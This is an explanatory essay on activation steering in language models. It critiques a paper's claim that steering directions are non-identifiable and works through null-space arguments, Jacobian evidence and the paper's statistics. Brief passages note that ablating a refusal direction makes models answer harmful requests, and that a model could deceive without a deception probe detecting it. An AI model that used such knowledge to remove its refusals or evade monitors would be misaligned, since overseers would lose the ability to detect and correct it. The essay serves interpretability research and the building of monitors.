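# Identifiability of activation steering directions and whether they are internal representations

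## What activation steering does and what is claimed from it

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it runs. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged. Researchers have used it to make models more polite or formal, to raise or lower their tendency to refuse requests, and to switch the language in which they answer. When a vector works, researchers often call it the model's representation of politeness, honesty, or refusal. This inference needs more support than the fact that the vector works, because many different vectors may work equally well.

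### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. At each layer and token position, the model has one vector of d numbers, called the activation, where d is usually in the thousands.

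A layer does not overwrite the activation it receives. It computes an update and adds it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the update has two parts: an attention module brings in information from other token positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position's vector on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, write the step for layer ℓ in this way, leaving out a rescaling operation:

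h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

The residual stream is the running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

This arrangement makes steering easy. Every layer writes to the residual stream by adding a vector, so an experimenter can add one too, and the remaining layers will process the altered sum as they would any other. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a fixed vector has different effects in different contexts, since the later layers respond to the whole activation and not just to the added vector.

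### The standard recipe

The experimenter begins with contrast examples, two sets of texts meant to differ only in the concept of interest. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, used 50 pairs of prompts for each of five traits, one of them politeness, with one prompt in each pair set up to bring out the trait strongly and the other weakly. The experimenter runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

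v = (mean of h over the texts with the concept) − (mean of h over the texts without it)

This is the difference of means, the commonest steering vector. While the model generates new text, the experimenter then replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α, the steering strength, sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes away from the concept. The last step is to measure the output, for example by having a separate classifier score how polite the replies are.

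In a toy example, each activation has only two numbers. If activations average (3, 1) on the polite prompts and (1, 1) on the rude ones, then v = (2, 0), and steering with α = 0.5 moves an activation of (1, 4) to (2, 4).

The recipe does not specify which layer to use. Venkatesh and Kurapath used the middle one. Researchers more commonly choose the layer by testing candidates on held-out examples, according to *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a candidate vector for every layer and for several token positions, then kept the one that was best at both inducing and suppressing refusal with little other effect on the model. They selected the vector for its effect on behaviour, without considering how well it matched anything the model computes with.

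### Adding a direction and removing it

Directional ablation is the companion experiment. Let r be the steering vector rescaled to length 1. The product rᵀh (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) is a single number, the amount of h that lies along r. Ablation subtracts exactly that amount:

h′ = h − r rᵀh

After ablation, the activation has no component along r, because rᵀr = 1 and so rᵀh′ = rᵀh − (rᵀr)(rᵀh) = 0. In the toy case r = (1, 0), and ablation turns (1, 4) into (0, 4). Steering with a negative α instead subtracts the same vector from every activation, however large the activation's component along that vector. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at only one layer but ablate at every layer and token position, which prevents later layers from adding the component back.

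Roughly, addition tests whether a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models. Adding the refusal direction made the models decline harmless requests, and ablating it made them decline far fewer harmful ones. The researchers concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

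Addition tests sufficiency only roughly, and ablation tests necessity only roughly. On the strict definition that Barez and colleagues give, a component is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Addition leaves the rest of the model running, so a positive result shows only that v is enough in combination with everything else. Ablating r may remove the behaviour because r overlaps with some other direction that the behaviour needs.

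The addition and removal tests can also disagree. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tests a direction for output language, found by principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which activations vary most. Adding the direction reliably changed the language in which models answered. Removing it had a strong effect in some settings but never completely erased the model's language identity. The paper interprets the direction as a useful part of a representation that may be spread more widely. With only the addition test, an experimenter could easily have called it *the* language direction.

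### The linear representation hypothesis

The recipe draws on a general idea about neural networks called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, which they summarize as claiming that networks "represent input features as directions in activation space". The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features and has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Because the weak version covers only some features, it cannot establish whether a given model represents politeness as a direction at a given layer.

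### Control, information and representation

A sentence such as "we found the model's honesty direction" can make three different claims about a vector v. The control claim is that adding αv to an activation changes how honestly the model behaves. The information claim is that an observer can tell from an activation's component along v whether honesty is involved. The representation claim, the most ambitious, is that the model itself uses v to encode the concept of honesty, so that its later computation depends on the component along v because of what that component indicates.

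A heating system shows the difference between control, information and representation. Cutting the power cable turns the boiler off, so the cable gives control, but nothing about it varies with the room's temperature. A wall thermometer carries information about the temperature, but the boiler would run the same without it. Only the thermostat's sensor represents the temperature in the sense that matters here, because it varies with the temperature and drives the boiler by doing so.

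Language models show similar separations between reading and control. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable variable may be epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present in the activations but has no causal effect on the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports cases of control without readability in a study of function vectors, which are steering vectors that make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. Across 72 combinations of task and model, 10 vectors steered the model successfully although the logit lens, a tool that reads an intermediate activation as if it were the final one, did not reveal the answer at any layer. In only 3 combinations did the logit lens reveal the answer while steering failed. This is decent evidence that a vector can steer a model when the logit lens cannot read the answer. It is weaker evidence that the information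 was absent, since another tool might have found it.

Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish the formation of a representation (a simple classifier can recover the feature from the activations) from its use (later computation relies on it). They say the literature often conflates the two, and they propose stating every such claim for a named model, location in the network, feature and set of inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply similar caution to steering. An experiment in which the output varies with α establishes what they call a "control handle". It does not establish that the model represents the concept, which would mean that v corresponds to an internal variable through which the model computes its answer. The direction v may instead mix several concepts, or it may affect the output by a route that the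 model does not normally use.

For a vector v to represent a property, the part of v that carries information about the property must also be the part that affects the output. A vector can pass separate tests for information and control without meeting this condition. Suppose that the first number in a two-number activation rises with politeness but all later layers ignore it, while the second makes replies politer when an experimenter raises it but is unrelated to politeness in ordinary text. The vector (1, 1) passes both tests, because an observer can read politeness along it thanks to the first number, and adding it makes replies politer thanks to the second. But later layers don't use the information about politeness, which is only in the first number. The example is artificial, and a difference of means would produce such a vector only if the contrast examples happened to differ in the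 second number too.

How often researchers overclaim is hard to measure. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the methods behind them support. That figure is uncertain because this was a pilot study and the judgments depend heavily on how one interprets verbs like "encodes".

### Why the stronger claim matters

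Some uses of steering require only control over the model's behavior. For example, a developer who wants a politer chatbot can steer it and only needs to check its replies.

A monitor reads a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when, say, a direction associated with deception becomes active. Monitors usually rely on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned probes from diagnostic tools into safety monitors, which often catch problems earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read the text. Demand for such tools is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports a concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will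 catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

A monitor for deception only needs v to carry information about whether the model is deceiving. But its builders measure that information on the examples they have, and they need it to hold on inputs nobody has collected. If the model's deceptive behaviour depends on v, there is reason to expect the reading to change whenever the model deceives. But if v was only correlated with deception in the examples, the model could deceive in a new situation without the reading changing.

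Explaining a model's behaviour depends more directly on the stronger claim. Lindsey notes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator who reports that activation along the honesty direction fell just before a false statement is proposing that the drop was a cause of the statement. If the only evidence is that adding v makes answers more honest, the investigator has shown that v can change honesty, but not that it did so in this case.

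### What it means for a direction to be identifiable

A quantity is identifiable when the available data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we cannot identify them, because they could be 3 and 7 or −90 and 100. If we also learn that they differ by 4, we know they are 3 and 7. If we instead assume that they are equal, we get 5 and 5, but that answer depends on the assumption being true. Their average is identifiable from the sum alone, because it is 5 whatever the numbers are.

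For a given set of contrast examples, layer and token position, the difference of means is exactly one steering vector. The doubt is about whether the model's behaviour can show which direction is responsible for it. Venkatesh and Kurapath call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies of it, produces the same outputs across all prompts and steering strengths. Two vectors are observationally equivalent if no measurement in the chosen set can tell them apart.

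Whether two steering vectors can be told apart depends on which measurements are in the chosen set. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two steering vectors may have the same effect on every output but differ in a way that another measurement inside the model would reveal. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that when only the outputs are measured, every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents, at least for pushes small enough that their effects add.

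## Why output alone may not fix a unique direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath use a short linear algebra argument to support their claim that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents. They assume an experimenter who has full access to a model with fixed weights, steers it at a single layer, and judges the result by the model's outputs.

### The linear argument

Let h be the activation at the steered layer on a prompt x, and let o be the list of scores that the model gives to the V tokens in its vocabulary. The Jacobian J(x) is a table with V rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which token i's score changes as the j-th number in h increases. For a small enough push, the effects of the separate numbers add up, so the steered output is

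o(x, v, α) ≈ o₀(x) + αJ(x)v

where o₀(x) is the output without steering.

Now suppose that some nonzero vector v₀ satisfies J(x)v₀ = 0. Adding v₀ to the steering vector makes no difference to first order:

J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v + J(x)v₀ = J(x)v

The same holds for v + βv₀ for any number β. Unless v₀ is parallel to v, each β gives a vector pointing in a different direction. A single v₀ therefore gives infinitely many vectors with the same first-order effect as v.

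The vectors that J(x) maps to zero form its null space. This space has d − r dimensions, where r is the rank of J(x), the number of independent directions to which the output responds. Under the linear approximation, if r is less than d, infinitely many steering vectors with different directions are observationally equivalent to v (Proposition 1 of the paper).

The algebra is right, but it's less clear whether language models meet its conditions. The definition of observational equivalence covers all prompts, so the same v₀ must satisfy J(x)v₀ = 0 for every x. It also covers all steering strengths, while the approximation is accurate only for small ones.

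### A three-coordinate example

Suppose that an activation has three components, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the experimenter measures one behaviour score, equal to h₁ + h₂. The Jacobian is the single row (1 1 0). Adding (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 5) to the activation raises the score by 1, although the third vector points about 79 degrees away from the first. Because the score is linear, adding any of these vectors at strength α raises it by exactly α.

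The ambiguity has two causes. The score does not depend on h₃, so (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) change it by the same amount. The score also adds h₁ and h₂, so (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have the same effect too. If the experimenter also measured h₁ − h₂, (1, 0, 0) would raise this second score by 1 and (0, 1, 0) would lower it by 1. But (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would still be indistinguishable, because neither score depends on h₃.

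Whether the output fixes a unique direction v depends on what the experimenter measures. A single score gives one equation in v per prompt. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so politeness scores on 50 prompts give at most 50 equations and leave at least 4,046 dimensions of v unconstrained. The only assumption needed about the model is the linear approximation.

When the experimenter records the scores of all the tokens, counting equations and unknowns doesn't show whether the output determines a unique v. A vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or more, so one prompt gives far more equations than v has unknowns, and the Jacobian could have the full rank d. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this, and their case for a null space in the full output is empirical.

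Most current models rescale the final activation to a standard size before computing token scores, so changing that activation's length without changing its direction has almost no effect on the output. At the last layer, the null space therefore contains the line along the activation. This line differs between prompts because the activations differ. A vector that changes only the activation's length on one prompt will change its direction on another, and the output will change.

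### Different prompts, different null spaces

The definition requires equivalence on all prompts, so a vector satisfies it only if it lies in the null space of every J(x). The intersection of these null spaces can be much smaller than any one of them. The following table continues the three-coordinate example with a model whose score responds differently on three prompts.

| Prompt | Jacobian | Effect of (1, 0, 0) | Effect of (0, 1, 0) | Effect of (1, 0, 5) |
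|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 1 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1 0 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (0 1 2) | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The null space for prompt 1 is a plane containing (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Adding prompt 2 leaves only the direction (0, 0, 1), and adding prompt 3 rules that out too. The three rows form a matrix with determinant −2, so the three effects together determine the steering vector completely, although each prompt alone leaves two dimensions undetermined. But if the third entry of the Jacobian were zero on every prompt, (0, 0, 1) would stay in the shared null space no matter how many prompts the experimenter added.

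Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise in an appendix that the intersection of the null spaces across prompts matters, and they argue that real models resemble the case where it never vanishes. They reason that if activations affect the output through the same limited set of directions on every prompt, then the Jacobians share a null space that more prompts can't shrink. This follows, but they did not test the premise by measuring Jacobians on different prompts. They illustrate it with a diagram in which the output of Qwen2.5-3B depends on the same 139 of 2,048 dimensions for every prompt.

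An earlier paper contains a suitable test. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to know which of a network's weights could change without affecting its outputs. Part of their answer uses a matrix that combines the Jacobians from n inputs:

K = (1/n) Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)

For any direction u, uᵀKu is the average over the n inputs of ‖J(x)u‖², the squared size of the output's first-order response to u. This average is zero only if every term is zero, so the directions with uᵀKu = 0 are exactly those with no first-order effect on the output for any of the n inputs. In the table above, K has such a direction when it is computed over the first two prompts, but not over all three. Bushnaq and colleagues derive the result for simple fully connected networks and say that it extends to transformers. They don't expect gradients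 in real networks to have exact drops in rank.

The squaring matters because Jacobians with opposite signs can cancel in an ordinary average. If the Jacobian is (0 0 1) on one prompt and (0 0 −1) on another, the average is zero and h₃ appears to have no effect, even though it changes the output on both prompts.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, turns the idea into a procedure. It stacks the Jacobians from all inputs into one tall matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular input directions and the strength of the response to each (its singular value). Directions with singular values near zero are discarded. The main version uses the effect on the next layer, and a variant uses the effect on the final layer. The method isolated relevant features in small networks trained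 on modular addition and image classification, but on two small language models its features were no easier to interpret than those from a standard method. That result concerns how interpretable the remaining directions are, so it isn't evidence for or against a shared null space.

Jacobians appear to vary a good deal between prompts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models, from the middle layer to the last. Their 96 prompts included Wikipedia articles in six languages, program code, poems, contract clauses and recipes. The average Jacobian was unlike the individual ones, both in the strengths of its responses and in the directions it responded to. The researchers compared only the 100 strongest directions of each matrix, so they didn't measure the shared null space. But their results make it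 risky to infer that space from one prompt or from an average.

Ostrow and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which every prompt has a large null space but the intersection of those null spaces is empty. Each matrix responds strongly to a few directions and weakly to the rest, but the strong directions vary at random between matrices. With two coordinates, for example, the matrix for one prompt might multiply h₁ by 1 and h₂ by 0.01, while the matrix for another does the reverse. One coordinate has almost no effect on each prompt, but every direction has a clear effect on at least one of the two prompts.

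Real models probably lie between this extreme and the fixed set of directions that Venkatesh and Kurapath assume. Ostrow and colleagues model a Jacobian as the sum of a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to each context. In real models, they find some directions whose effects are much more consistent across contexts than those of random directions. But this doesn't show that any direction consistently has no effect. A direction that does nothing through the shared part still drops out of the intersection if it has an effect in even one context.

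### Small effects and zero effects

Proposition 1 needs directions with exactly zero first-order effect. Measurements of trained models mostly show directions with a small one.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in three models. For Llama 3.1 8B, they multiplied the Jacobians together to see how a small change at the first layer affects the final activation. The product had an effective rank of 6.7, out of 4,096 dimensions, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. Training seems to create this bottleneck. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the full product was about 326 with random initial weights and about 42 near the end of pretraining. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar decline in effective rank across layers, using a matrix computed separately for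 each input.

Even when the effective rank is 7, the other 4,089 directions can still affect the output. Fernando and Guitchounts square the singular values, convert the squares into shares pᵢ that sum to 1, and calculate the effective rank as exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). If a matrix has singular values 10, 1 and 1, the shares are about 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the effective rank is about 1.1. But the exact rank is still 3, and a push along the second direction has a tenth of the effect of an equal push along the first, which an experimenter could easily detect.

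The same study suggests that the exact rank is full, or nearly so. It reports each layer's condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Typical values range from hundreds in the middle layers of Llama to about a million in the early ones. These values are large but finite, so the smallest singular value isn't zero. A layer like this maps no direction exactly to zero, and neither does a chain of such layers. However, the researchers passed single activations through each layer without the preceding tokens, and their calculation stops at the final activation, before the model rescales it and computes token scores. Still, the strict condition of Proposition 1, a rank below d, looks doubtful for the part of the model they studied.

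Venkatesh and Kurapath support the condition with effective ranks they computed, 57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B. (They say that this leaves null spaces of 94% and 86% of the dimensions, but those ranks would give 98.6% and 93.2%.) They computed the ranks from the covariance matrix of activations on 200 prompts, which shows the directions in which activations vary. These can be quite different from the directions to which the output responds, which the Jacobian shows. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction with a strong average effect on later layers may account for arbitrarily little of the variation in activations. Also, if each prompt supplies one activation, a covariance matrix from 200 prompts has a rank of at most 199, even for a model whose output responds to all 4,096 directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge as a limitation that they did not directly verify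 the link between the covariance matrix and the Jacobian.

A weaker version of the proposition still holds. If J(x)v₀ is tiny on every prompt, then v and v + v₀ produce nearly the same outputs, and an experimenter with imprecise measurements will treat them as equivalent. The set of such vectors is limited, however, because the difference in outputs between v and v + βv₀ grows in proportion to β and becomes detectable once β is large enough.

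More data also helps in the weaker version, but not in the exact one. Suppose a push of length 1 along some direction changes a score by s, and each measurement has random noise of typical size σ. After N prompts, an experimenter can estimate a steering vector's component along that direction to within about σ/(s√N). If s is zero, no number of prompts is enough, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue statistically in their appendix. If s is a hundredth of its value for another direction, the experimenter needs 10,000 times as many prompts to reach the same precision. That might be impractical when the measurement is a classifier's score on randomly sampled text, but it is less of an obstacle with token scores, which an experimenter can calculate almost without noise.

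### Null spaces without the linear approximation

The first-order approximation can also hide large effects. Suppose the score is h₁ + h₃² and h₃ starts at 0. The first-order effect of h₃ is then zero, so the Jacobian does not distinguish (1, 0, 0) from (1, 0, 5). At α = 0.01, these directions raise the score by 0.01 and 0.0125 respectively. At α = 0.1 the increases are 0.1 and 0.35, and at α = 1 they are 1 and 26.

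Venkatesh and Kurapath note that the error grows with α² and say that it was negligible in their experiments, which used strengths up to 3. They leave a proof for the nonlinear case to future work, since it would need information about second derivatives. The value of α alone doesn't show whether a push is small, because the length of the push is α times the length of v.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, offer a definition that needs no derivatives. Let ψ be the computation that the model performs from the steered layer onwards, and let H be a set of activations. The behavioural null space is

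N(ψ, H) = {u : ψ(h + u) = ψ(h) for every h in H}

This set contains every change, of any size, that leaves the output exactly the same for every activation in H. By definition, the same vector must work for every activation, so there is no separate step of intersecting null spaces. Adding activations to H can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

Despite its name, a behavioural null space need not be a vector space. If the output depends on h₃ only when h₃ exceeds 10, and h₃ starts at 0, then adding 5 to h₃ has no effect on the output, but adding 20 does. The set can therefore contain a vector without containing four times that vector, so an experimenter has to check each steering strength separately.

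It also matters which activations are in H. The vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect at strength α if ψ(h + αv + αv₀) = ψ(h + αv) for every h. So adding αv₀ must leave the output unchanged at the *steered* activations h + αv, and it isn't enough for this to hold at ordinary activations. Suppose the output is h₁ + max(0, h₁ − 2) × h₃, and h₁ never exceeds 1 on ordinary text. Then h₃ doesn't affect the output at any ordinary activation. Starting from (1, 0, 0), the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) both give an output of 2 at α = 1. At α = 3, the first gives 4 and the second gives 34, because steering has raised h₁ above 2, where h₃ affects the output.

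Grant and colleagues introduced the definition to judge when an intervention that produces unnatural activations is harmless, and they also study cases where it isn't. They describe changes that have no effect in some contexts but alter behaviour in others, and note that finding all of these would require testing every possible context. They give an approximate test for a single altered activation. The experimenter fits a low-dimensional flat surface through the nearest natural activations, isolates the part of the altered activation that lies off the surface, and checks whether that part belongs to the behavioural null space. Grant and colleagues warn that the test may fail, especially for effects that appear only in certain contexts.

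A change that doesn't affect the model's output may still affect intermediate activations. For example, a layer might copy h₃ into the next activation, where later layers don't use it.

### Changing the weights along with the vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath describe a second kind of non-uniqueness, which is separate from Proposition 1. Suppose that a layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W. Choose any invertible matrix A, replace every activation h with Ah, and replace W with WA⁻¹. If the steering vector changes from v to Av, the layer receives the same input as before:

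WA⁻¹(Ah + αAv) = W(h + αv)

The rewritten model behaves identically, with and without steering, but its steering vector points in another direction. There are infinitely many choices of A. Something similar happens in the attention modules of ordinary transformers. Bushnaq and colleagues note in their paper on degeneracy that only the product of two particular weight matrices affects the output, so many pairs of matrices give the same model.

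An experimenter can't use this symmetry to find equivalent steering vectors for a frozen model, because the symmetry also changes the weights. Let W be the row (1 0) and v = (1, 0), so that steering with α = 1 raises the layer's input by 1. Let A be the matrix that swaps the two coordinates. In the rewritten model, the weights are (0 1) and the steering vector is (0, 1), and steering again raises the input by 1. But if the experimenter adds (0, 1) to the original model, whose weights are still (1 0), the layer's input doesn't change.

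The equation above describes a single layer without a residual stream. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to its input and passes on the sum, so the same change of coordinates would have to apply to the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream would have to change to match. The rescaling steps restrict the choice of A further because they depend on the activation's length. Rotations preserve length, so they can work once the weights absorb any scaling of individual coordinates, but an arbitrary invertible A can't.

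Because of the symmetry, the numbers in a steering vector have meaning only relative to a particular set of weights. This is a reason not to compare directions between two separately trained models coordinate by coordinate. The symmetry doesn't make a direction ambiguous within one model, because it changes the activations, weights and vector together and preserves the relations between them.

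## Experiments that add a random orthogonal vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of five traits, they computed a difference of means v from 50 pairs of contrast examples and chose a random vector v⊥ perpendicular to v. They generated replies to 100 test prompts, steering once with v and once with v + v⊥, and scored the replies for the trait. If v⊥ is as long as v, the sum points 45 degrees away from v. If two vectors that far apart have the same effect, we can't tell from the outputs which one the model uses.

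The scores were close. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. The mean d was 0.119 for one model and 0.131 for the other. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.12 means that a random reply from the higher-scoring group scores higher than one from the lower-scoring group about 53% of the time.

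The gap could be this small because the added vector has no effect on the trait, as Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude, or because the score hardly responds to steering at all. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how much v changes the score compared with no steering.

### Whether steering changed the scores

The first version of the paper instead compared steering with v⊥ alone to steering with v, and reported that v⊥ had between 95.6% and 101.5% of v's "efficacy". One early abstract, under the title *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, gives the range as 95–100%.

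This result conflicts with the null-space argument, though it may look like strong evidence that steering vectors aren't unique. A vector in the null space has no first-order effect on the output, so adding it alone should produce about 0% of v's effect. If v⊥ worked as well as v, adding both should work about twice as well, but the scores for v and v + v⊥ were nearly equal.

The table below shows three possibilities on an invented politeness scale, where the unsteered model scores 50.

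| Possibility | Score with v | Score with v⊥ | Score with v + v⊥ | v⊥ as a share of v | v + v⊥ as a share of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only v works | 70 | 50 | 70 | 71% | 100% |
| Both work, and their effects add | 70 | 70 | 90 | 100% | 129% |
| Neither works | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The reported results are close to 100% in both of the last two columns, which is consistent with neither vector working. They would also be consistent with each vector reaching the maximum score on its own, but it would be odd for a random vector to make replies as polite as a vector built for that purpose does.

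One early experiment did include an unsteered condition. In a version of the paper that covers three traits (formality, politeness and humor), the researchers measured formality at steering strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. They report that the curves for v and v + v⊥ stayed within 0.022 of each other for Qwen and 0.023 for Llama, a deviation of less than 2.5%. They don't say how far either curve rose from its value at α = 0, and the curves would also overlap if neither vector changed formality. Since 0.022 is 2.5% of 0.88, the formality scores were probably around 0.9, which would leave steering little room to raise them if the scale ends at 1.

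The three-trait version used lexical heuristics, which are rules that score a text by the words it contains. I expect such a coarse score to make equivalence easier to find, because it misses differences that a finer score would catch, although Venkatesh and Kurapath call this a conservative test of equivalence. A rule that counts "please" and "thank you", for example, gives the same score to two replies that use those phrases equally often, even if they differ in every other way. The latest version improves on this by adding pre-trained classifiers, but even a good classifier's scores need to be compared with an unsteered baseline.

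### How much a small difference proves

If each condition has 100 independent replies, the standard error of d is about √(2/100), or 0.14. The average absolute value of d would then be about 0.11 even if v and v + v⊥ had identical effects. The reported means of 0.119 and 0.131 are therefore close to what we'd expect if v⊥ made no difference to the score.

However, the 95% margin of error for a single trait is about ±0.28, so a measured d of 0.12 is also compatible with a true difference of 0.4. The margin would be narrower if both conditions used the same prompts and replies to the same prompt tended to get similar scores.

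The differences were larger when the researchers varied the kind of prompt, with d near 0.7 in places in the latest version. The three-trait version describes four sets of prompts:

- standard prompts for the trait
- new topics, such as medicine and law
- new genres, such as emails and tweets
- safety-related prompts, such as ethical dilemmas

With two models and three traits, this makes 24 conditions. The values of d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, with a mean of 0.35. Venkatesh and Kurapath call most of these effects small and conclude that the equivalence persists. But if the true differences were zero, some of the 24 values should be close to zero, and none is. v⊥ seems to have had a modest but real effect on the scores.

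Whether a d of 0.35 matters depends on the size of v's own effect. If v raises politeness by three standard deviations, v⊥ changes that effect by about a tenth, but if v raises it by only half a standard deviation, the change is more than two thirds.

The paper is also unclear about what this test varied. One passage says the researchers extracted vectors separately for each set of prompts and tested them on that set, while another refers to vectors extracted in one environment and tested in another. Only the second procedure checks whether a given pair of vectors stays equivalent when the prompts change. The researchers suggest that the larger values come from contexts that partly constrain the steering vector. That is plausible, but it is evidence against a null space shared by all prompts, since v⊥ is not in that space if it has a real effect on even one set of prompts.

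### Fifty random directions and a principal component

Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran a test with 50 random orthogonal directions, which makes the result less likely to depend on one unusual draw. But nearly all random directions in thousands of dimensions are alike in having only a tiny component along any particular direction that matters.

Suppose that small pushes to the activation change the politeness score only through their component along one direction g. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, along g. The largest component among 50 such vectors would be about 0.04. If v also has length 1 and its component along g is 0.3, then v moves the score about 19 times as much as a typical random vector and more than 7 times as much as the strongest of the 50. Adding any of the 50 to v would barely change the score.

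This would happen even in a model with no null space, where every direction has some effect on the full output, so the 50-direction test can't show that a null space exists. It can only confirm that a single trait score leaves most of the steering vector undetermined, which already follows from counting equations and unknowns.

The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the difference of means and a principal component of the activations. It ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

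The signs of these values are arbitrary, because activations that vary most along u vary equally along −u, and software may return either. A cosine of −0.54 therefore shows as much agreement as +0.54. Ignoring signs, the closest pair was about 57 degrees apart, so the two methods found different directions. But principal component analysis finds variation from any source, so if the prompts differ more in topic than in politeness, the first component may mostly reflect topic. The two directions are evidence of non-uniqueness only if they have the same effect on the output after the experimenter has corrected the principal component's sign.

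### Effects on the logits

One of the paper's tests avoids trait scores altogether. It compares the model's token scores, known as logits. Write ℓ(v) for the list of logits when the model is steered with v. The researchers calculated

R = ‖ℓ(v) − ℓ(v + v⊥)‖ / ‖ℓ(v) − ℓ(v_rand)‖

where v⊥ has the same length as v, and v_rand is another random vector of that length. In the three-trait version, R ranged from 0.49 to 0.90. Venkatesh and Kurapath take values below 1 as support for Proposition 1, because adding v⊥ changed the logits less than the random comparison did.

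But the two distances measure different things. Both conditions in the numerator include v, so the distance between them reflects only the effect of v⊥. In the denominator, v_rand replaces v, so the distance reflects the effects of both removing v and adding v_rand.

This makes R less than 1 even when v⊥ has a large effect. Suppose that v, v⊥ and v_rand each change the logits by 1 unit, in perpendicular directions. The numerator is then 1 and the denominator is √2, the diagonal of a unit square, so R is about 0.71. If v⊥ were in the null space, R would be 0.

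We can also use R to estimate how strongly v⊥ affects the logits, a calculation that the paper doesn't make. Let a be the size of the change caused by v and b the size of the change caused by v⊥. Assume that v_rand also causes a change of size b, perpendicular to the change caused by v. Under the linear approximation,

R = b / √(a² + b²), so b/a = R / √(1 − R²)

Applying this formula to the paper's six values gives the last column below.

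| Model | Trait | Reported R | Estimated effect of v⊥ relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Formality | 0.76 | 117% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Politeness | 0.75 | 113% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Humor | 0.90 | 206% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formality | 0.49 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Politeness | 0.65 | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Humor | 0.64 | 83% |

The same kind of estimate for the five-trait version gives a range of 54% to 105%. These percentages are rough because they assume that the changes in the logits are perpendicular, which may not be true. Even without that assumption, b/a is at least R/(1 + R), which is 33% for the lowest value in the table, so v⊥ is well outside the null space.

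The paper also reports that steering with v and with v + v⊥ gave the same most likely next token in 81% to 96% of cases. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often steering with v gives the same token as no steering. If steering rarely changes the most likely token, agreement will be high for almost any vector. Also, even if each token had an independent 94% chance of matching, only about 5% of 50-token replies would match throughout.

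### A different explanation in the appendix

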